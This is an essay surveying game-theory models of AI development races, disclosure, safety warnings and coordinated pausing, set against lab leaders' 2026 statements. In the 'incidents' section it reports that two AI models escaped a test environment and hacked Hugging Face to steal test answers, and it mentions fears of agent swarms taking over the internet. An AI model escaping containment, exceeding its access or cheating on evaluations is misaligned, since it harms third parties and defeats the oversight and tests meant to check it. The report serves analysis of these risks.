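When the finish is 100 steps away, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 30.8 each instead of the 51 they would each get if both followed precautions. When it is a million steps away, each does better by following precautions whatever the other does. The danger and the prize are the same in both cases, but over a million steps the prize comes to only a hundredth of a unit per step, so ordinary income matters much more.

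Even a nearby finish creates no dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed advantage of two unsafe developers over two safe ones. Here the unsafe pair finishes 1.5 times as fast, so the threshold is 33 percent. But unsafe development tends to spread whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent here. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The 3 appears because the unsafe developer's two payoffs add up to three times the safe developer's. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would do better if they were all safe, but they tend to end up unsafe.

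The distance to the finish is fixed in this model, but a real lab can act only on its estimate of that distance. If enough respected people announce that AGI is two years away, they may move the whole industry from the right-hand column to the left without changing anyone's position in the race. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close AGI is might have a strong influence, though they don't model it. The developers in their model also don't look ahead, because they copy whichever strategy has done best so far. A lab can't learn the value of a prize by copying others if nobody has won it yet, so the argument about beliefs works only if labs think ahead.

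The model also assumes that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found less unsafe development when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. This difference probably doesn't help much at the frontier, where a handful of labs all compete directly.

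The history of the atomic bomb fits the idea that people race harder once they think they are close to succeeding. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4 percent of GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race that became more decisive as uncertainty fell. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would have raised spending anyway.

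### What an announcement can prove

Labs learn about their rivals partly from what the rivals choose to tell them. How much a lab should believe a rival's claim depends on how much the rival would lose by making it falsely.

Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. An executive's forecast that their company will build AGI by 2028 is close to cheap talk. A lab far behind can make the same forecast as one nearly there, so the forecast is weak evidence of progress if both would gain from being believed.

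A costly signal is an action that is worth taking only if the claim it supports is true. Suppose investors will give a lab an extra $10 billion if they think it is close to AGI. The lab can sign a computing contract with a net cost of $4 billion if it is close, because customers will pay for most of the capacity, and $14 billion if it isn't. Only a lab that is close gains by signing, so signing makes its claim credible. But signing shows only that the lab's leaders believe they are close, so an overconfident lab would sign too. Signing is also weaker evidence if the investors would bear most of the loss.

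A firm can also signal strength by giving away useful knowledge. In *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, Anton and Yao analyze innovators that do this. A firm with little else to rely on would lose too much by doing the same.

Releasing a model is a costly signal that also provides evidence, because anyone can test the model. The tests can prove that the lab has at least that much capability, but they don't show how much more it has. Fudenberg and Koh model this gap by letting firms observe a rival's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A lab that studies every release by its rivals therefore knows roughly how capable their internal models were some months ago.

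Verifiable evidence is evidence that a lab can withhold but can't fake, such as a test result that an outside evaluator has confirmed. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) gives the examples of a drug company that publishes audited trials without details of the drug, and SpaceX, whose launches demonstrate its rockets without disclosing their technology. In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but not that it hasn't. For the same reason, a lab may find it easier to convince rivals that it is ahead than that it has slowed down.

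In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." He was bluffing, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already thought the Soviets were well ahead, but the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000.

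Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the bluff backfired because the Soviets never proved their claim. In their model, a state that only suspects it is behind takes more risks than one that knows it has no chance of winning. But proof might not have discouraged the United States, since a country with fewer missiles can always build more. When the Soviets did prove their abilities that same month by launching Sputnik, the United States sped up its own program and had a satellite in orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues count Sputnik as a close race between rivals who could see each other's progress, and their model predicts this response in such a race. That is reasonable, but the bluff and Sputnik differ both in how good the evidence was and in how large the gap seemed, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

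A lab's statements also reach audiences other than its rivals. Investors want to hear that a breakthrough is near, and recruits want to work where it will happen. A government deciding whether to regulate or subsidize AI will want to know how soon it might be dangerous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) notes that financial disclosure can reveal a firm's strategy and its commitment to innovation, and competitors can read it too. A lab may therefore announce its progress even though it expects rivals to respond, because it gains more from the other audiences than it loses to rivals. Rivals who understand this will discount what they hear, but they can't ignore it, because a lab that really is close to a breakthrough has the same reasons to say so.

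Rivals can also watch for signals that a lab did not mean to send. IESE Business School describes how short-term investors look for increases in research spending and hiring before a company announces anything, and a competing lab can do the same. Where rivals can respond easily, a rumor may be enough to prompt them. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao complaining that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it.

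### When news of a rival discourages a laggard

Khrushchev's plan was not foolish in principle, because firms that fall behind sometimes do give up. Economists have modeled this discouragement since the 1980s. In Kocourek's version, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. They choose how much effort to put in at every moment, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm's best effort is proportional to how much its position would improve with one more breakthrough. If the firms know each other's progress and don't discount the future, and if the prize and the cost of effort are both set to 1, Kocourek's equations give these efforts:

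| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm has none** | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| **Firm has one** | 0.38 | 0.67 |

When a firm without a breakthrough learns that its rival has one, it cuts its effort by about 30 percent, because its own next success would only bring it level with its rival. A firm that already has one breakthrough raises its effort by about 75 percent on hearing the same news, because the next success by either firm decides the race.

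News of a rival's progress thus spurs a laggard to pursue if it can still contest the lead, and discourages it otherwise. The same condition matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states racing to deploy a risky technology. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits to use the technology until it has caught up, while a very hostile one that is close behind cuts corners.

Some evidence for this view comes from the drug industry. Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials to study how firms respond when a competitor announces an early-phase trial. Firms invested less in a therapeutic area after such an announcement from a strong rival and more after one from a weak rival. A weak rival's success may suggest that the area is promising without making the race look unwinnable.

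AI labs are probably more likely than drug companies to pursue a rival that gets ahead. A drug patent can shut competitors out for years, but knowledge about AI leaks quickly, and the leading labs have often matched each other within months. A lab that hears of a rival's advance therefore has good reason to think it can catch up. This could change if labs come to believe that the leader's AI will soon do enough AI research to make the lead permanent. A lab far behind might then give up, but one close behind might race even harder because it thought this was its last chance to catch up.

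Some firms that are behind wait instead of chasing the leader or giving up. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay its entry to learn from what happens to rivals that go first.

A firm that makes a breakthrough also has to decide whether to announce it. Announcing discourages a rival that has no breakthrough but spurs one that does. Kocourek finds that a firm announces immediately only if breakthroughs take a long time, because then its rival probably doesn't have one yet. If the research is easy, neither firm announces. Once one firm has announced, the other always keeps its success secret.

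A rival's silence is hard to interpret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm discloses an early success to claim the reward for it, but hides a later one in the hope that its rival will soon quit. A firm that has found nothing after long enough quits. After a while, a silent firm might have failed, succeeded or left the race.

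Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. A larger prize may therefore make labs race harder and leave them knowing less about each other's progress.

Forcing every firm to disclose may not help. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti find that when firms are identical and the winner takes all, the amount they disclose doesn't affect welfare, because they compete away all the gains in any case. When firms differ in how much they disclose, rules that push them all to disclose more can backfire. However, the paper models a risky investment rather than a shared disaster.

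### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A lab may also reveal its progress when it means only to warn the public. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a lab that finds verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. If the lab warns the public, defenders can take precautions. But advanced labs make such findings more often, so rivals also take the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead. Ding cites Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, which OpenAI's chief executive called "fear-based marketing."

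Suppose lab A has made a dangerous finding. Labs in this position are advanced with probability *q*, and lab B will want to speed up if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above *u*. That threshold already accounts for the warning making B more cautious. By reporting, A gains *b*, which includes the value to A of the precautions that defenders take, but it also loses an amount that varies randomly between 0 and *C*. If B speeds up, A loses *K_H* if A is advanced and *K_L* if it isn't. *K_H* is larger because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose.

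Let *q* be 0.6, *u* 0.4, *K_L* 1, *K_H* 2, *C* 5 and the reward 1.5. If B never responded to warnings, advanced labs and other labs would report equally often. There would then be a 60 percent chance that a warning came from an advanced lab, so B would want to speed up. But if B always responded, an advanced lab would lose 2 by reporting and gain only 1.5, so it would stay silent. Only labs that weren't advanced would issue warnings, and B would have no reason to speed up.

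In equilibrium, B therefore responds only some of the time. It does so just often enough that a warning means a 40 percent chance that A is advanced, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and not. Ding shows that the probability of a response is the reward divided by this number:

*K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*)

Here that is 2 + 0.16/0.2 = 2.8, so B speeds up after 54 percent of warnings (1.5/2.8). If a government or the public raises the reward from 1.5 to 2, B speeds up after 71 percent of them.

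| | Reward of 1.5 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a dangerous finding | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Other labs that report one | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Chance that A is advanced, given a warning | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 54% | 71% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads B to speed up | 6.9% | 12.2% |

The higher reward tempts more of the advanced labs to report, which by itself would make B more confident that A is ahead. But B now responds more often, which deters just enough of those labs to keep B's confidence at 40 percent. B's leaders would give the same estimate of A's progress before and after the reward rose, even though the chance that a dangerous finding sets off a response has nearly doubled.

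This complicates the idea that beliefs set the pace, because the race speeds up here even though B's belief about A does not change. The exact match depends on having a single rival with a single threshold. When Ding lets the rival's cost of speeding up vary, the rival's belief rises somewhat with the reward, but less than it would if the rival did not adjust its behavior.

In this model, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident even though they provoke rivals, provided that A cares about a shared accident and gets nothing else from reporting. A then warns only when it expects the precautions to reduce risk by more than B's response increases it. Warnings may not reduce risk if A receives outside rewards such as publicity or subsidies, or if B's response endangers people whose losses A ignores. In one of Ding's examples, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage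 points when the reward is moderate and raise it by 0.077 points when the reward is higher.

In the model, labs of both kinds report more of their dangerous findings when they also have a confidential channel. Suppose A can warn defenders without B finding out, and gets 1.75 for this instead of the 2 it gets for a public warning. An advanced lab will go public only if the extra 0.25 makes up for the expected loss from B speeding up, which is 2 multiplied by the chance that B does so. If that chance were above 12.5 percent, every advanced lab would choose the confidential channel. With the channel, B speeds up after 12.5 percent of public warnings instead of 71 percent.

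This depends on the channel not leaking and on Ding's assumption that B keeps to its planned pace when it hears nothing. But many people in the labs say that each lab races because it assumes the others are racing. Withholding news of A's progress would not slow such a rival down, and the rival might speed up less if it learned that A was further behind than it feared.

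## The view that labs race because they cannot slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But he added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why companies that want to slow down together find it so hard.

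On this view, the labs are all going faster than they would like, and they need a way to slow down together more than they need persuading.

### What the labs have asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Felstead, 2026), and it had in mind a pause that labs could verify. Felstead adds that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. The following week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote a memo proposing an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

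In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, lab employees cited "intense competitive pressure" as a reason against slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ..."

The signatories asked only for the tools, not for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." OpenAI similarly wrote in its endorsement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. In an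 assurance game, such knowledge could matter by itself, since each lab slows down once it is confident enough that the others will.

Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress "will still seem fast." He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
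- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks that some of this would need government support to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis wrote that the details "need working through, but the direction is correct." *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said of the outside evaluators that "we will do the same." He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News,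 2026).

Amodei and Altman were thus willing to let outside evaluators monitor their labs without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators can report how fast a lab is advancing, but they don't limit its speed, and both men left that to joint action. Musk and Hassabis named no step that they would take alone.

Amodei argues that even if American labs slow down together, Chinese developers will pull ahead if the slowdown exceeds the American labs' lead. The Trump administration had already objected to any pause on these grounds. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the objection as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei thinks the most feasible global agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks a shared regime for testing models would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI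 that improves itself harder still. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei returned to the speed limit in a second essay, as a principle for legislation.

Promising to slow down if everyone else does commits a lab to little when everyone else probably won't, so these statements are weak evidence that the labs want to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has reason to like a rule that keeps everyone in place. That explains Anthropic's position better than Altman's or Musk's, since their companies would be agreeing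 to stay behind. But Berkowitz suggests that all three may prefer limits they helped to write to the ones that Congress might impose.

### The incidents that changed minds

In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had taught itself to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had broken out of a test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

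Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally," according to Axios, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A week later, the employees published their statement.

Amodei says two things changed his mind, and the OpenAI incident was one of them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and he wants every lab to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. The other was that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mostly because developers now use AI to help build its successors. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time.

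OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the simplest version of the view, since a lab did slow down alone. But the pause covered only parts of the company's frontier development, and OpenAI had an urgent problem to fix, so it may have lost little by pausing.

### When rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms that advance at the same fixed speed and each decide only when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

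Once a firm's rival has stopped, the firm still gains by continuing if the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. The stopping threshold is the point at which the hazard reaches that growth rate.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent a year. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 10 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year. (All rates are continuous.) Fudenberg and Koh's formula then puts the threshold at ln(0.5/0.1)/0.4, or 4.0 years.

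If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the threshold. At that point, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will follow. Stopping first therefore puts a firm at no disadvantage. The same reasoning works with more than two firms. The last one running would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. Firms that can see each other stop in this way don't need a treaty or fines.

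Even when the firms can see each other clearly, they stop later than they would if they chose together. When both advance, each firm's profits grow by only 25 percent a year, so both would rather stop together once the hazard reaches 25 percent. That happens after 2.3 years, when they have run a 31 percent chance of disaster. They actually stop at 4.0 years, when that chance has reached 63 percent. Between those dates, each firm would still gain by continuing if its rival stopped, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and seeing each other doesn't help. It helps only after 4.0 years, when they are in an assurance game.

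The argument also assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can start again, the threat of resuming might either prolong the race past the threshold or help the firms stop before it.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Whoever stops first falls behind in the meantime, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the threshold has already passed. The effects on profit are the same as before, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard is a constant 100 percent, which over a year means a 63 percent chance of disaster. Taking their unit of time as a year, a firm's prospects are worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

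- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices

The sooner a rival learns that a firm has stopped, the more the firm gets from stopping first. If the average delay is longer than a cutoff, stopping first is worth less than the 1.18 a firm gets from continuing to race, and endless racing becomes self-enforcing. Each firm races because the other does, and disaster is certain eventually, although both would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together. Stopping together is still an equilibrium, so they may manage it.

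In this case the cutoff is 15 years. AI labs would surely notice within 15 years that a rival had stopped, so delay alone poorly explains a race this dangerous. Delay matters more when the danger is lower or the firms are less patient. With a hazard of 55 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, the cutoff falls to two years.

When news travels faster than the cutoff, the firms always eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so both keep going for a while past the threshold. With fast detection this delay is short, because a firm that holds out gains only what it can earn before its rival notices.

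### Trust, and why faster detection can backfire

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if it saw that firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm be either "rational" or a "crazy type" that never stops. A lab that thought AI was safe would behave like the crazy type, and so might one whose government would not let it pause.

If the average delay is two years and everything else is as in the last example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

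- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Nobody stops, because a stop would probably go unanswered.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, there are two possibilities. Rational firms may all stop at an agreed moment, or they may race forever. Neither will stop first.
- Above 17 percent, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 percent trust it is at most 4 percent.

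Faster detection makes it safer for a firm to stop first. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped, which can ruin a plan to stop at the same moment. The next table shows the value of a firm's options when it thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the agreed moment | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
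| Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first and hope the rival follows | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Never stop | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, a rational firm stops at the agreed moment, because waiting for the proof would mean running a large risk for a long time. If it takes one year, each firm does better by waiting, so neither stops and the proof never arrives. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If proof takes three months, stopping first is worth more than racing, so one firm can stop first and the other can follow. Even then, the probability that two rational firms race forever can be as high as 56 percent.

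More monitoring doesn't always help, but in this example faster detection backfires only in a narrow range, when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below 5 percent, even instant detection can't save the firms.

These trust levels are low because the hazard is high. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a firm will try for it even when success is unlikely. With a three-month delay, lowering the hazard from 100 to 55 percent a year raises the trust a firm needs before it will stop first from 6 to 19 percent.

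### Pacing alongside safety research

Amodei's proposal is closer to the second model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because he is not asking anyone to stop for good. In this model, firms can change speed whenever they like. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people know how to handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

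A firm's profits grow at rate *a* when it develops at top speed, and shrink at rate *b* when its rival does. If both race, each one's profits grow at *a* − *b*, and if both pace, at *g*(*a* − *b*). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) in growth. In return, the firms avoid the danger of racing. Because that danger may grow as they leave safety further behind, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as costly. Two firms that start level on the threshold do at least as well by pacing as by racing if:

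effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

When a firm faces a rival that always races, the cutoff for slowing down is higher, at (1 − *g*)*a*. The rival hurts the firm's profits at rate *b* whatever the firm does, so by slowing down the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of its own growth and gets nothing from the rival in return.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, times a firm's current profit flow, and racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + effective hazard) times that flow.

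| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

The middle row shows the situation the labs say they are in. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is on the safety threshold with a small lead, which its rival could close in 0.2 units of time. If the leader keeps racing, it gets 0.345. If it paces until its rival draws level and both then pace, it gets 0.370. But if the rival keeps racing after drawing level, the leader has to race again too and gets only 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety.

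The leader loses little by slowing down alone compared with what it gains if its rival slows down too, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same. A firm with a bigger lead would have more to lose, but the example suggests that labs facing this much danger would not need much reassurance that their rivals would join them.

The middle region is (1 − *g*)*b* wide, so it exists only because the firms hurt each other's profits. Faster safety research lowers both of its cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and an effective hazard of 0.3 is enough to make pacing stable, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. This fits Amodei's point about 2023. If researchers had little to learn from a slowdown then, *g* was close to zero, and pacing would have meant almost no progress. A real lab could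 also raise *g* by spending more on safety.

A firm facing an effective hazard above the upper cutoff may slow down even though its rival won't. This could explain OpenAI's pause in July. The breach may have briefly convinced the company that continuing was too dangerous, whatever its competitors did.

### Hidden models

Firms in the basic model always see each other's capabilities. In another version by Fudenberg and Koh, a deployment lag hides new models, so a firm that has agreed to pace can race in secret for the length of the lag, and a longer lag lets it build a bigger lead. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater keeps that lead and earns higher profits from it until disaster strikes.

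In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09. Racing in secret is more tempting when it is less dangerous, so after this modest fall in the hazard, the firms must watch each other about seven times as closely. At a hazard of 0.5, they can't tolerate any lag.

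Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would take this step alone. It is more useful than critics allow because it makes a later agreement easier to keep. But evaluators shorten the lag only if their findings reach rivals, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative findings in October.

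In this version of the model, only deployed AI systems are dangerous. The incident at OpenAI involved a prototype that the company never meant to release, so real labs can cause harm with systems that nobody outside has seen. That makes secret racing more dangerous than it is in the model, though perhaps also a little less tempting, since labs face the risk before they earn any profit.

Faster detection never backfires here, though it can in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats, so it has less need to wait for proof before slowing. Faster detection is more likely to backfire when firms make commitments they can't undo and doubt that their rivals will follow. This is less of a worry for the labs, which have mostly discussed temporary measures.

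### When labs think the danger is small

At an effective hazard of 0.3, each firm in the example gets 0.435 by racing and 0.400 by pacing. Neither firm wants an agreement to pace, so even monitoring every chip in both companies would make no difference. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms also discount the future steeply enough, two firms that start level on the safety threshold will race forever in every equilibrium, whatever threats or promises they make.

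The firms in the model know how dangerous racing is, but real labs have to estimate the danger and act on their estimates. If the true hazard is 0.9 but both labs believe it is 0.3, they will race and get a payoff of 0.345, believing it is 0.435. Better evidence about the danger might correct this mistake, but better monitoring of each other would not.

The condition for pacing is also strict. Suppose racing together makes each lab's profits grow by 20 percent a year, and pacing together makes them grow by 10 percent. Pacing is then worthwhile only if racing carries an effective hazard of at least 10 percent a year. A lab that expected a 10 percent chance of disaster over a decade, or about 1 percent a year, would prefer to race. The condition is so strict because a firm in the model loses only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if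 firms counted any of the harm to everyone else, and lab leaders who fear for the world presumably do count it.

One unconvinced lab may be enough to prevent an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms with different profits can sustain permanent pacing only if each prefers it to racing. Two labs that disagree about the danger are in much the same position. The worried lab would pace if the other did, but the other would rather race, so the worried lab races too unless it is frightened enough to slow down alone.

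More fear does not always slow the race, either. In a variation on *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger from existing technology continue after both firms stop. Only the growth of the danger then restrains the firms. A danger that is high but steady can't stop the race, and raising it by the same amount at every level of technology makes the race longer, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little left to protect. An incident should therefore slow labs down if it convinces them that the next model will be much more dangerous than the current one, but it may not if it convinces them that today's models are already likely to ruin everyone.

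Whether the labs are in the middle region depends on what their leaders believe, and the statements made in 2026 support different answers. Hassabis and Amodei said in January that they would prefer a joint slowdown, which would put them above the lower cutoff. But most of those who signed in July wanted a way to slow down later, as one would expect if they thought pacing wasn't yet worthwhile. Their request would make sense in that case, because coordination tools are of little use until the labs are worried enough to want them, and by then it may be too late to start building them.

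## The views that racing defeats its own purpose or ought to be won

Many people in the labs say they race reluctantly. Some critics think racing harms whoever does it, so even a selfish developer should stop. Others think a lead is worth having and want the right side to get it. Both groups write mostly about the United States and China, but the dispute also matters to the labs, because people who oppose slowing American companies usually cite China as the reason.

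### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are trying to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its ASI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk. Pausing slows a state down, but one of the two always builds ASI in the end.

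Suppose one state leads by Δ. If both race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). This has the same form as Gan's formula, with 1/*σ* in place of *k*. When *σ* is small, even a small lead is nearly decisive. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15, measured in the same units as Δ.

A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. In this model, a disaster can be much worse than losing even for the most bitter enemies, who considered the two equally bad in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

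If two states are level, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, and both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If one of them races, it raises its chance of winning to 82 percent but creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing is better if *C* is above 1.6, meaning that the drop in payoff from losing to catastrophe is more than 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing.

Pausing is much less attractive against a rival that races. A state that pauses alone wins only 18 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and take the risk anyway. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which each does better to pause only if the other does.

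For states that are not level, let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state does better to pause alongside a paused rival if:

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

It does better to pause even against a racing rival if:

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

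The next table shows the values of *C* that produce each outcome, again with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

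The follower is the main obstacle to a joint pause. A weak follower rarely wins, so racing greatly improves its chances while adding little danger. The leader has less to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway.

Shrinking the prize makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, states that are level in the race can sustain a joint pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling *σ* has about the same effect. Someone always wins in Roussel and colleagues' model, so *σ* measures how much luck decides the winner, though they interpret it as doubt about whether ASI is possible.

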